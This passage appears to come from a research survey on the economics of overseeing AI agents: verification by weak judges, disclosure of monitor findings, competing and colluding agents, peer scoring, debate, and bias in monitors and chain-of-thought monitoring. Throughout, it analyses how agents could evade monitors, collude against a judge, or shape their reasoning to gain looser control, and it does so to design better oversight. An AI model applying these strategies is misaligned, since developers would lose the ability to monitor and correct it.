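Weak checks make the problem worse. Suppose a coding agent claims that its change meets all of 100 requirements, and the judge checks one at random each time. If only one requirement fails, each check has a 1% chance of selecting it. With a checker that is right 90% of the time, the judge needs 332 passes, and there is no useful guarantee that it will accept a true claim. With a checker that is right 99.9% of the time, the judge still needs 299 passes, and its guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is only 74%. A developer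 should look for checks that catch more errors instead of adding more of the same checks.

Splitting one demanding check into smaller ones can also help. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to verify the product of two matrices with the same total effort. Recomputing the whole product would expose any error, but they assume the person has a 6.2% chance of making a mistake, above the 5% limit. Five quick randomised checks reduce the highest chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3% and still accept a right one at least 91% of the time. These figures depend on how much easier the small checks are, which they assumed and did not measure.

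Judges often want to follow up on something suspicious instead of checking at random. The guarantee still holds if each check has a known probability of being random. If half the checks are follow-ups and the proof doesn't count them, the 98% checker in the table needs 11 passes instead of 5.

The values of q and c are the hardest part to justify. They have to hold at every point in the exchange and against any strategy, including giving accurate answers in a form that is hard to check. A judge that is right 98% of the time on ordinary pull requests may do much worse on pull requests designed to confuse it, so a developer has to measure c on submissions from agents that are trying to cause mistakes. The same applies if the checker is a language model.

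Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, without fixed checks or a running score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of them. When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9%, though so small a difference could be due to chance. In a separate test on harder questions, where Sonnet was free to answer honestly, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones. Questioning without checks of known strength can thus leave a judge unable to usefully tell true claims from false ones.

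### Telling the agent what the monitor found

A developer also has to decide how much of a monitor's findings to share with the agent. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* separates what a monitor can detect from how the developer uses and discloses the findings. Better monitoring gives the developer more options, but sharing everything may not be the best one, because what the developer does with the findings can change the agent's incentives to behave well.

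The audit example shows why. With a temptation of 0.5 and a penalty gap of 2, the agent behaves well if it thinks there is at least a 25% chance that the monitor will catch it. Suppose the monitor can see the agent's actions in 30% of tasks, and a scan before each task tells the developer whether that task is one of them. If the developer keeps the results secret, the agent always behaves well because it faces a 30% chance of being caught in every task. If the developer shares them, the agent behaves well only in the 30% of tasks where it knows the monitor can see its actions.

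If the monitor can see only 15% of tasks, secrecy doesn't work, because the risk is too low and the agent misbehaves every time. Full disclosure secures good behaviour in 15% of tasks, and partial disclosure can raise that to 60%. The developer issues a warning in all the tasks the monitor can see and in another 45% that it can't. The risk after a warning is then 15/60, or exactly 25%, which is enough to make the agent behave well. The calculation is the same as for the coding agent's test suite, except that the developer is now the sender and the agent is the receiver.

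Like the coding agent, the developer has to follow its rule. If it issued warnings in every task, they would carry no information, and the agent would go back to misbehaving. The agent doesn't have to trust the developer's claim of a 25% risk, since it can learn over many rounds of training how often a penalty follows a warning.

In Agarwal and colleagues' review protocol, a random draw decides which unflagged answers go to the judge. The draw takes place after the agent has answered and the auditor has decided whether to flag the answer, and neither of them sees it, so neither can behave well only on the answers that the judge will review.

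Results are harder to keep secret from an agent that learns from them. If a developer penalises the agent only when the monitor catches it, training can steer the agent towards misbehaviour that the monitor misses, even if the agent never sees a report of the results.

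## Using several agents with different interests

A judge that can't inspect everything could get help from a second agent. If the second agent gains when the judge rejects the first agent's work, it has a reason to run the tests the first agent avoided and report the results.

### When competition forces full disclosure

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) studies several senders that choose their tests at the same time. The judge sees every result, so a sender can add to what the others reveal but can't remove any of it. An outcome is therefore an equilibrium only if no sender would gain by revealing more.

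Their main theorem lets a designer check this separately for each posterior. With two or more senders, an outcome is an equilibrium exactly when each sender's payoff curve touches its concave closure at every posterior that occurs. This means no sender could gain from a further test that splits one of these posteriors into several.

Suppose the coding agent faces a critic that gets 1 whenever the judge rejects a change. When the posterior is between 0 and one half, the judge rejects, so the coding agent gains from a further test that raises the posterior to one half for some of these changes and lowers it to 0 for the rest. When the posterior is at least one half but below 1, the judge accepts, so the critic gains from a test that proves some of the changes sound and leaves the rest just below one half. Only at posteriors of 0 and 1 can neither agent gain from another test, so the judge learns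 whether each change is sound, and its payoff rises from 0 to 0.3.

A second copy of the coding agent would not have this effect. Full disclosure would still be an equilibrium, because neither copy could hide what the other revealed. But the scheme that gets 60% of changes accepted would also be an equilibrium, and both copies would prefer it. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that senders always weakly prefer the less informative of two comparable equilibria, so a developer shouldn't rely on the copies to choose full disclosure.

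They also prove that adding senders, making their interests more opposed, or preventing collusion never makes the set of equilibria less informative. They assume that tests are free and that every sender can run any test, including on changes that have passed another sender's test.

A real critic misses some faults. Suppose the developer rewards the critic for each unsound change it exposes, so it reports every one it finds, but it finds only half. The coding agent can then choose a suite that passes 6/7 of unsound changes instead of 3/7. The critic catches half of the unsound changes that pass, so the judge accepts the same 60% of submissions as before and its payoff is still zero. The critic has to find more than 57% of unsound changes for the judge's payoff to rise above zero. If it finds 90%, the judge's payoff is 0.23.

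Competition can produce nearly full disclosure even when agents' interests aren't perfectly opposed. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) covers senders whose payoffs always add up to zero. Each sender can secure its full-disclosure payoff by revealing everything, so none can get more than that in equilibrium. Typically, the senders reveal the state in every equilibrium, and they almost reveal it if their payoffs are only close to zero-sum.

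According to *Collective Sampling* (2023), senders reveal less when they disclose information over time than when they all choose their tests at once. In a laboratory experiment with people by Wu and Ye (*Competition in Persuasion*, 2021), two competing senders who took turns revealing information together revealed more than a single sender did, but not everything.

Competition also draws out less information when each agent reports only on its own proposal, as when several coding agents submit rival fixes. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020), each sender discloses more as the number of rivals grows, but full disclosure occurs only in the limit as that number goes to infinity.

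### Biases that cancel out

Most agents are probably not pure advocates like the coding agent and the critic. They may want the user to do well but also have other goals. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies when a user who consults several such agents does as well as they would with one perfectly aligned agent. The user here, like the judge, receives information and chooses an action.

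Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a in state y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be agent i's payoff. Collina and colleagues require non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. No agent has to be well aligned, but some weighted average of their payoffs must come within ε of the user's. They call this approximate market alignment.

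Their main example is a doctor who consults medical models, each with a payoff that depends on the patient's recovery but also favours one drug maker. Suppose three makers sell one drug each, and a model's payoff is the patient's benefit plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average payoff across the three models is the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor prescribes. Setting c to −0.1 removes this constant, so ε is zero.

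If the third maker sponsors no model, the average bonus is 0.15 for two of the drugs and 0 for the third, so the smallest possible ε is 0.075. The theorems below allow the doctor to lose up to twice that, because neither model favours the third drug when it is only slightly better.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The coding agent and the critic don't meet it, but their rivalry still forces full disclosure. Neither one's payoff depends on whether a change is sound, so no average of their payoffs can resemble the judge's. A developer who wants to meet the condition could give both agents the judge's payoff, then add 0.5 for acceptance to one and 0.5 for rejection to the other. The two bonuses average to a constant, so the agents' average payoff is the judge's payoff plus that constant.

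### Three guarantees for the user

In the model, each agent commits to a conversation rule, as when a developer freezes a model's weights. The user knows the rules, talks to the agents and then acts. All the agents have the same information, and the user may have some of its own. Collina and colleagues prove three guarantees that hold in every equilibrium among the agents.

| What the user does | Assumption besides market alignment | User's payoff |
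|---|---|---|
| Consults all agents and responds optimally | An aligned agent could teach the user the best action | At most 2ε below its payoff with an aligned agent |
| Consults all agents, reports its beliefs honestly and chooses with some randomness | The user's information and the agents' are substitutes | At most 2ε below the first best, minus further error terms |
| Evaluates all agents and then uses only the best one | None | At most 2ε below its payoff with an aligned agent |

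The proof for a user who consults every agent and responds optimally is short. In any equilibrium, if one agent switched to the rule an aligned agent would use, the user could ignore the others and get at least what it gets with an aligned agent. The user would also learn its best action, and would take that action whichever agent had switched.

In equilibrium no agent gains by switching, so each agent's payoff, and therefore the weighted average of their payoffs, is at least as high as it would be after the switch. That average is within ε of the user's payoff, apart from the constant, both before and after the switch. The user's equilibrium payoff is therefore at most 2ε below its payoff with an aligned agent.

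The guarantee for an honest, slightly random user assumes that the user can learn roughly how good each action is, which is weaker than assuming that an aligned agent could teach the user exactly what to do. The agents' information and the user's own observations are substitutes when knowing one makes the other less valuable, as when both see noisy versions of the same thing. The error terms shrink very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With two possible actions, the bound guarantees nothing until the conversation passes 10¹⁶ rounds, even if ε is zero. Real conversations may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

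The guarantee for a user who picks one agent is the most practical. Each agent's payoff depends on the user's action, even if the user picks another agent. If the user were doing worse than the guarantee, any agent could get the user to pick it by offering an aligned agent's rule, and by the same averaging argument, at least one would gain from doing so. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that senders become fully informative when the receiver hears from only one of them. According to Collina and colleagues, that result assumes that each sender has some chance of being perfectly aligned.

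All three guarantees depend on agents that take one another into account. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor's and defence lawyer's payoffs add up to the judge's. Suppose each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist. The prosecutor then reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer makes half of the guilty defendants look like the innocent ones. The judge's average payoff is 5/3 instead of 2. A developer who trains each agent separately against the judge may get this result even if the agents' biases cancel perfectly.

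Yachbes and Tardos, whose bound covers a single misaligned sender, describe market alignment as a positive guarantee that applies when models are diverse enough. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the approach to many users, with separate weights for each. The assumption that senders have the same information also matters. In *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026), each sender privately observes a different part of the state, so rivals can't expose information they don't have.

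### Testing whether biases cancel

Collina and colleagues looked for combinations of models that match a user better than any single model. In one experiment, they prompted GPT-4.1 mini to rate 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset as an ordinary person with common sense would. These ratings stood in for the user's preferences. They then created 100 slightly different agents by having GPT-4.1 reword the prompt 100 times and GPT-4.1 mini rate the scenarios under each version.

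Another experiment used average human film ratings from the MovieLens dataset as the user's preferences. The agents were 100 versions of a prompt describing an average film viewer. In both experiments, the researchers fitted non-negative weights to part of the data and measured the error on the rest.

When all 100 agents were available, the best combination had a mean squared error 52% lower than the best single agent's on ETHICS and about 75% lower on MovieLens, so a typical error was about 31% and 50% smaller. The combinations used only about 18 agents on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. Results were similar when the prompts described different types of people, such as utilitarians and lawyers for the moral scenarios and fans of different genres for the films.

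The researchers compared nine language models' answers with people's answers in OpinionQA, a collection of responses to American opinion surveys. They sampled 50 people from each survey panel. The best non-negative combination of the models consistently matched people better than the best single model.

These experiments support the idea that a group of models can contain a better match than any single member, but they don't establish the condition in the theorems, because mean squared error averages over cases, while ε has to cover every action and state that could matter in equilibrium. On ETHICS, the "user" was the same language model as the agents, so any bias in that model could not show up as an error.

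Collina and colleagues also simulated the game in which the user picks one agent. They used three tables of payoffs, each with five or six agents. Two tables were invented, and one was built from MovieLens, where the agents were fans of different genres. The agents took turns offering the user a better deal whenever it also benefited the agent making the offer, until none could gain. The researchers separately searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the user.

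The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical bound, though it sometimes equalled it. On MovieLens, taking turns gave a better result than the worst equilibrium for about a quarter of the groups. Adding agents generally helped, and going from one to two usually made a large difference. These games had only one round of messages, and the user's beliefs were always correct.

### Shared biases and deals between agents

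Collina and colleagues also show how market alignment could arise without anyone planning it. If each agent's payoffs equal the user's plus independent errors that average zero, the errors cancel in a large enough group. With two actions and two states, their formula requires 254 agents for a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.1, and even then the user could lose 0.2.

Adding agents doesn't remove errors they all share. Suppose one drug maker funded much of the research that every medical model learned from, and all the models favour its drug by 0.2. Every weighted average of their payoffs also favours it by 0.2, so ε can't fall below 0.1 however many models the doctor consults.

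In the MovieLens experiment, a plain average of 100 agents did worse than the best single agent, which is a sign of this problem. The average would have been very accurate if the agents' errors had been independent. Zhou's judges from different model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, which also suggests that models share errors. A developer should therefore choose agents with different biases, not just many agents.

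Agents can collude even when their interests are opposed. The coding agent and the critic can't both gain from a deal about a single change, because one gains only if the other loses. But they can both gain by trading across changes if some changes matter more to one agent than to the other. Suppose the coding agent's payoff is 2 for an accepted large change and 1 for an accepted small one, while the critic's is 1 for a rejected large change and 2 for a rejected small one.

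| Arrangement | Coding agent | Critic | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure on both changes | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Critic silent on large changes, coding agent silent on small ones | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 |

The figures are averages for one large and one small change. Under the deal, the judge accepts 60% of large changes and no small ones. Each agent would still gain by breaking its promise, so something such as repeated dealings or joint training has to hold them to it. The developer can remove the incentive to make such a deal by giving both agents the same relative stakes. If the critic also got 2 for large changes and 1 for small ones, the two payoffs would always add up to 3, and no deal could benefit both.

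Agents may also fail to reach an equilibrium. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that finding one sender's best scheme is NP-hard even with one other sender, if there are many states and actions. Different messages from the other sender leave the judge with different beliefs, so the sender has to design a single scheme for what amounts to several judges. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

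Full disclosure is an exception when each state has a single best action, because the senders can each reveal part of the information that identifies that action. With 100 possible actions and three senders, each sender needs only ten different messages.

Hossain and colleagues also used neural networks to search for local equilibria, in which no sender gains from a small change to its scheme. Some of the equilibria they found were better for the senders than full disclosure. Market alignment doesn't rule out such outcomes, because Collina and colleagues' proof relies on agents considering a large change, such as switching to an aligned agent's behaviour. Gradient-based training usually moves in small steps.

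### Scoring agents against one another

When nobody can check the truth directly, a developer can score each agent's report against another agent's. Bergemann and colleagues give a two-agent example that also fits code review. Suppose half of all changes are sound, and two agents review each one. Neither agent finds a fault if the change is sound, but exactly one does if it is unsound, and each agent is equally likely to find it. The developer wants to approve every sound change and block every unsound one, but each agent prefers to approve everything.

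An agent that finds no fault should assign probability 2/3 to the other having found none. An agent that finds a fault knows that the other found none. Each report therefore implies a prediction about the other agent's report. The developer rewards accurate predictions with a score equal to twice the probability given to the other agent's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of the predicted probabilities.

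| Agent's own report | Score if the other reports no fault | Score if the other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that found no fault expects 5/9 from saying so and 1/3 from inventing one, while an agent that found a fault gets 1 from reporting it and 7/9 from hiding it. Telling the truth earns 2/9 more than lying in both cases. The rest of the reward cancels the agent's gain from approving changes and sets a prohibitive penalty for any action that the two reports don't call for.

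The developer doesn't need to know which changes are sound, but has to know what each type of agent believes about the others. Different types must also hold different beliefs, or the score can't separate them. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the developer can use large enough rewards to implement any rule for actions that the agents are able to take. They assume rewards are free and can be any size, which is more plausible for numbers in a training run than for payments to people.

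However, honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If one agent always reports a fault and the other never does, neither gains by changing its report, and together they block every change. Agents can also score higher by colluding. If both always report no fault, they score 7/9 each, compared with an average of 2/3 for honesty. An agent acting alone would deviate, because it could score 1 by reporting a fault. Copies of one model with shared weights can't deviate separately, so training them on their joint score could lead them to approve everything.

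There is some evidence that peer scoring can work with language models. Bergemann and colleagues describe experiments by Qiu and colleagues (2026) in which peer scoring recovered most of the accuracy that models had lost to deceptive fine-tuning. An expert model estimated how one agent's answer should predict another's, so the developer didn't have to know this in advance.

### Making each agent's reward depend on the other's action

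Bergemann and colleagues also describe a mechanism that works on actions instead of reports. Suppose two agents each set the memory limit for one of two identical servers. Both agents know the right limit, θ, but the developer doesn't. Each agent prefers θ plus its own bias, and losses are squared distances, as in the software release example. The developer's loss is the sum of the two limits' squared distances from θ. If the biases are −1 and 1, the agents choose θ − 1 and θ + 1, and the developer's loss is 2.

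The developer doesn't know the size of the biases, but does know that they are mirror images. In this case, the mechanism amounts to fining both agents

½(1/η − 1) × (gap between the two limits)²,

where η is a parameter that the developer sets. With η at 0.1, the fine is 4.5 times the squared gap. The agents then choose θ − 0.1 and θ + 0.1, and the developer's loss falls to 0.02. At these limits, each agent's gain from moving slightly closer to its preferred point exactly equals the increase in its fine.

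The fine for disagreement works here because the agents' biases are equal and opposite, so the midpoint of their limits is θ. In general, such a fine doesn't lead agents to the right answer, because they could agree on a wrong one. Bergemann and colleagues give more complex rewards for biases that are not equal and opposite. The gap between the agents' actions reveals both biases, and the rewards then cancel them. This requires that a higher bias in one agent always goes with a lower bias in the other, and that the developer and the agents know the exact relationship. The agents must also know the state.

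If the developer assumes the biases are equal and opposite but they are really −1 and 0.5, the loss is about 0.14, compared with 1.25 without the fine. But if both agents have a bias of 1, they choose the same limit, so the fine is zero and the developer loses 2, as before. The fine corrects for differences between the agents' biases but not for any bias they share. How best to couple rewards when the biases could take any values is an open problem.

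### Debate as a contest between senders

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI agents argue about a claim and a human judge picks the winner. Each agent wants only to win, so their interests are as opposed as those of the coding agent and the critic. But the judge in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model can take in any amount of evidence, while theorists of debate ask what a judge can achieve with far less time or ability than the debaters.

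*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2024. One debater claims that a long computation, which may include human judgements, would probably end in "yes". The debater goes through the steps in order and states how likely each possible result is. The opponent can stop the debater at any step and dispute the stated probability. The judge then checks only that step, and the outcome of the check decides the debate.

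If the claim is true, an honest debater has a strategy that wins at least two thirds of the time, whatever its opponent does. The debaters' work grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and the judge can do much less work than the computation requires.

How much work the judge must do depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small errors in individual steps. Even when an error in the steps changes the final probability by no more than its own size, the protocol as stated requires the judge to draw about 20 million samples for the disputed step. If that step is a human judgement, each sample means asking a person a separate question. The result proves that efficient checking is possible in principle, but it doesn't give a practical procedure.

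An honest debater may also struggle if its opponent makes an argument so complicated that finding the error takes far more computation than making the argument did. Holland and colleagues describe a later protocol, prover-estimator debate, in which honest debaters can win with resources comparable to those of dishonest ones. This guarantee requires the argument's conclusion to be stable, which roughly means that it doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities.

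These theorems concern the verdict. Holland and colleagues prove that a debater can win honestly and still use its choice among acceptable answers to pursue another aim. In their example, a debater correctly shows that a bridge is unsafe, but picks evidence that also suggests maintenance was neglected, which nobody asked about. This doesn't harm a judge that only has to decide whether the bridge is safe, but it may mislead anyone who later relies on the transcript to assign blame.

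As a partial defence, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a pattern of small deviations across several steps, even if no single step is wrong enough to dispute. Longer patterns expose smaller deviations but give the judge more to check. Holland and colleagues also suggest shortening debates and restricting access to transcripts, though each measure would need its own analysis. A developer who uses debate only to accept or reject code could keep the verdict and discard the arguments, but would lose the explanation that makes the verdict easier to audit.

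## Choosing what powers to give a weak or biased monitor

A developer can make one agent a monitor with authority over another, instead of having the two compete. The monitor may be unable to do the task itself but still able to tell how far the other agent's aims differ from the developer's. Bergemann and colleagues analyse which powers such a monitor should have when it may also be biased.

Suppose a strong agent sets the memory limit for a server. The right limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 gigabytes, which we rescale to a state θ between 0 and 1. The agent learns θ before it acts but prefers a limit of θ + b. The monitor learns the agent's bias b but never learns θ, and it prefers a limit of θ + w. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the actual limit and the one it prefers. In the main example, b is 0.3 and w is 0.1, so the agent wants 30 gigabytes more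 than the right limit and the monitor wants 10 more.

The developer can give the monitor the power to approve or reject the agent, to choose which limits the agent may set, or to attach a reward to each limit. If the monitor rejects the agent, the limit is 1/2, which is the developer's best choice without knowing θ. The rewards can depend on the limit but not on θ. Each power includes the one before it. Approving or rejecting the agent is a choice between two sets of permitted limits, and forbidding a limit is the same as giving it an infinitely negative reward.

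### Approval

If the monitor approves, the agent chooses θ + b. This is always b − w away from the monitor's preferred limit, so the monitor loses (b − w)². If it rejects, the average squared distance between 1/2 and θ is 1/12, or about 0.083, and the monitor's own bias adds w² to its loss. It therefore approves when

(b − w)² ≤ 1/12 + w².

In the example, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is about 0.093, so the monitor approves. The developer then loses b² = 0.09, which is more than the 0.083 it would lose if the monitor rejected the agent.

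An unbiased monitor would have rejected this agent, but a monitor with a bias of just over 0.011 would approve it. The developer wants the monitor to approve agents with biases between −0.29 and 0.29. A monitor with a bias of 0.1 instead approves agents with biases between about −0.21 and 0.41, so it also rejects some useful agents that set limits slightly too low.

### Permitted actions

A monitor that can restrict the agent will set a cap, k. As in the software release example, the best cap equals the average preferred limit over the states in which it binds. These run from k − 0.3 to 1, and the monitor prefers 0.1 more than θ:

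k = (k − 0.3 + 1)/2 + 0.1, which gives k = 0.9.

In general, the monitor sets the cap at 1 + 2w − b, where w is the monitor's bias and b is the agent's. Here the cap is 0.9, so the agent chooses θ + 0.3 until θ reaches 0.6 and chooses 0.9 in all higher states. The developer loses 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054 from the lower states and about 0.009 from the higher ones, or about 0.063 in total. A developer who knew the agent's bias would set the cap at 0.7 and lose 0.054, so the monitor's bias makes the cap too loose.

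If the agent wants a lower limit than the monitor does, the monitor sets a floor instead. If their biases differ by at least one half, the monitor permits only its own preferred fixed limit, w + 1/2.

### Rewards

If the monitor can set rewards, it can impose a penalty on the agent of 2(b − w) per unit of memory, which is 0.4 here. The agent's own loss rises at a rate of twice the distance from its preferred limit, so it lowers the limit until that distance is 0.2, where the rate equals the penalty, and chooses θ + 0.1. This is the monitor's preferred limit in every state, and the developer loses w² = 0.01.

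More power can't hurt a monitor that knows b, but it can hurt the developer. The table shows the developer's loss when the monitor's bias is 0.1.

| Monitor's power | Agent's bias is 0 | Agent's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 0.090 |
| Permitted actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

If the agent is unbiased, the monitor serves the developer best by leaving the agent alone. A monitor with more power will use that power to move the agent towards the monitor's own preference.

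The developer has to choose the monitor's power before anyone knows the agent's bias. If these are the only two possible biases, approval is best when the chance of the larger one is below about 9%, permitted actions are best between 9% and 12%, and rewards are best above 12%. A larger monitor bias has the opposite effect, favoring approval over rewards. When the agent has a 5% chance of being biased, rewards are best if the monitor's bias is below about 0.06, and approval is best if it is above about 0.08.

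The developer could also set a single cap without using the monitor, chosen so that (1 − cap)² equals the average squared bias. If the two biases are equally likely, this cap is 0.79 and the developer loses 0.030, compared with 0.033 if it lets the monitor choose the permitted actions and 0.045 with approval. With a monitor bias of 0.1, the single cap beats both of these powers if there is any chance that the agent is biased. Rewards beat the single cap only when that chance is above about 15%.

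Even an unbiased monitor that chose which actions to permit would improve on the single cap by less than 0.003. So in this example, knowing the agent's bias helps the developer little unless the monitor can also set rewards.

### A menu that makes the monitor honest

Bergemann and colleagues also show how the developer can get the benefit of rewards without the monitor's bias. The developer writes a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the agent might have, and the monitor can only pick from the menu. The developer needs to know only an upper bound on the size of the monitor's bias.

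Suppose the bound is 0.1. The schedule for a claimed bias of b̂ charges the agent 2b̂ per unit of memory and forbids every limit outside the range from 0 to 1, with two exceptions. The agent may also choose 1.8 or −0.8 (280 or 20 gigabytes), and it receives a bonus of 0.64 for either. For a bound of w̄, the upper extreme must be greater than

1 + w̄ + √(w̄² + 2w̄),

or about 1.56 here. The lower extreme is 1 minus the upper one, and the bonus is the square of the distance from 1 to the upper extreme.

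If the monitor picks the schedule for the agent's true bias of 0.3, the charge cancels the bias and the agent chooses θ. The extremes are too far away to attract it, even with the bonus.

Without the extremes, the monitor would claim that the bias was 0.2, and the agent would choose θ + 0.1, up to a limit of 1. But when the extremes are available, an agent that still has a bias of 0.1 chooses 1.8 whenever θ is above 0.9. This happens in only a tenth of cases, but it raises the monitor's loss to about 0.056, compared with 0.01 for telling the truth. If the monitor overstates the bias, the agent chooses the lower extreme when θ is low.

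Bergemann and colleagues prove that the truth is the monitor's only best choice whenever the monitor's bias is within the bound. The developer therefore reaches the first best, a loss of zero, whatever the agent's bias.

### What the menu requires

The monitor's diagnosis has to be accurate, because under the menu an honest mistake has the same consequences as a lie. If a well-meaning monitor mistakes a bias of 0.3 for 0.2, the developer loses about 0.081, almost as much as if the monitor had rejected the agent. With an error of only 0.015, the developer loses about 0.01, as much as it would lose by letting a monitor with a perfect diagnosis but a bias of 0.1 set rewards freely.

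The rewards also have to affect the agent exactly as intended. Suppose the monitor correctly picks the schedule for 0.3, but the agent gives rewards twice the weight that the developer assumed. The bonus then outweighs the agent's dislike of the lower extreme, and the agent sets the limit at 20 gigabytes in about 63% of cases. A developer who trains a language model with rewards rarely knows this weight, and the model may learn a goal other than the reward.

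A charge per unit can cancel a bias only because losses are quadratic. If the agent's loss were the plain distance from its preferred limit, it would rise by 1 for each unit of distance. A charge of 0.6 per unit would then have no effect, while any charge above 1 would drive the agent to the lowest limit it could set. The bias must also be the same in every state, or the developer would need a charge that varied with the limit.

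Some tasks have no suitable extreme actions. For example, a developer can set a memory limit of 280 gigabytes but can't release software to 180% of users. The extreme actions also have to be real options, so a mistake can cause damage, even though the agent never takes them if everything works.

The distribution of the state matters too. If θ never exceeded 0.9, the monitor could understate the bias by 0.1 without risking a jump by the agent to the upper extreme. The best set of permitted actions also depends on this distribution. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example that amounts to right limits of 0.4 and 0.9, equally likely, and an agent with a bias of 0.1. If the developer permits only those two limits, the agent picks the right one every time, whereas the best cap loses 0.005.

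He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, study a developer who knows the agent's bias, b, but not how likely each state is, and who therefore judges each rule by its loss in the worst state. No fixed set of permitted actions can reduce this loss below the smaller of b² and 1/4, which the developer can already achieve by giving the agent either full discretion or none. A random rule does better. With a bias of 0.5, the developer could fix the limit at 0.25 a third of the time and otherwise let the agent choose anything from 0.5 to 1. This reduces the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.19, and the best random rule reduces it to about 0.17. With a bias of 0.3, the best random rule reduces the loss only from 0.09 to 0.081.

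### Making an agent better aligned or more predictable

A developer can also change how the agent is trained. Bergemann and colleagues compare training methods by the average bias they produce, b̄, and the variance of the developer's beliefs about that bias, σ². They call an agent more interpretable when this variance is lower. An agent with full discretion causes an expected loss of b̄² + σ², so lowering σ² reduces the loss as much as lowering b̄² by the same amount.

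Now suppose the developer sets a cap. The agent can claim any bias it likes, and the developer could offer a different set of permitted actions for each claim. But, as when more capable agents are also more biased, the agents that need the tightest cap could get a looser one by lying. Bergemann and colleagues prove that no such menu beats a single cap of

1 − √(b̄² + σ²),

provided that no possible bias is negative or larger than the cap itself.

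Alignment and interpretability are substitutes in this formula. The cap depends only on the sum of the two terms, so a developer can loosen it equally by reducing either term by the same amount. For example, an agent whose bias is known to be 0.3 should get the same cap, 0.7, as one whose bias is equally likely to be 0 or about 0.42.

But they are complements in value, meaning that improving one makes improving the other more valuable. A better-aligned agent gets a looser cap, and an unpredictable bias can do more harm when the agent has more freedom. The table shows the developer's loss with the best cap. In the last column, the developer learns the agent's actual bias before setting the cap.

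| Average bias | Bias 0.2 above or below the average | Bias always equal to the average | Bias 0.2 above or below, but diagnosed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.057 | 0.054 | 0.046 |
| 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.037 |

With the cap, making the bias predictable lowers the loss by 0.014 when the average bias is 0.2, but by only 0.003 when it is 0.3. Under full discretion, the reduction would be 0.04 in both cases. At a high enough average, making the bias predictable raises the loss. The developer loses 0.073 if the bias is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, and 0.075 if it is always 0.4. This happens because the cap already limits what the more biased agent can do, and making the bias predictable removes the chance of getting the less biased one.

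The best training method therefore depends on how the developer will control the agent. In one example, the developer can reduce the average bias only by accepting more uncertainty. If the agent will have full discretion, the best choice is an average bias of about 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.11. If the developer will set the best cap, the best choice is an average bias of 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.20.

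These conclusions don't apply to every kind of interpretability research. Bergemann and colleagues include tools that examine a model's internals, but reducing the variance while keeping the average fixed differs from finding out what a particular agent wants, which also moves the developer's estimate of the bias up or down. Accurate information of this kind can't raise the expected loss, because the developer could always ignore it.

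The complementarity can also disappear. In the table, a diagnosis is worth about 0.011 when the average bias is 0.3 but only 0.006 when it is 0.2. So a developer choosing between training methods has reason to improve alignment and predictability together, but a tool for diagnosing finished agents may be most valuable when alignment is poor.

### When the diagnosis comes from the agent

Bergemann and colleagues suggest that the monitor might infer the agent's bias from its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. But if this reasoning affects how much freedom the agent gets, the agent has a stake in what it writes, and its chain of thought may be no more reliable than cheap talk. This could happen even if the agent doesn't plan any deception, since training could favour reasoning that leads to looser control.

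Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. In AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties of frontier models that make monitoring possible, and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

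Suppose the agent's bias is 0.3, but its reasoning convinces the monitor that the agent has no bias. The monitor's own bias is still 0.1. The table compares the developer's loss in this case with the loss if the monitor knew the agent's true bias.

| Monitor's power | Monitor knows the bias is 0.3 | Monitor believes there is no bias |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Permitted actions | 0.06 | 0.09 |
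| Any rewards it likes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| The developer's reward menu | 0 | 0.34 |

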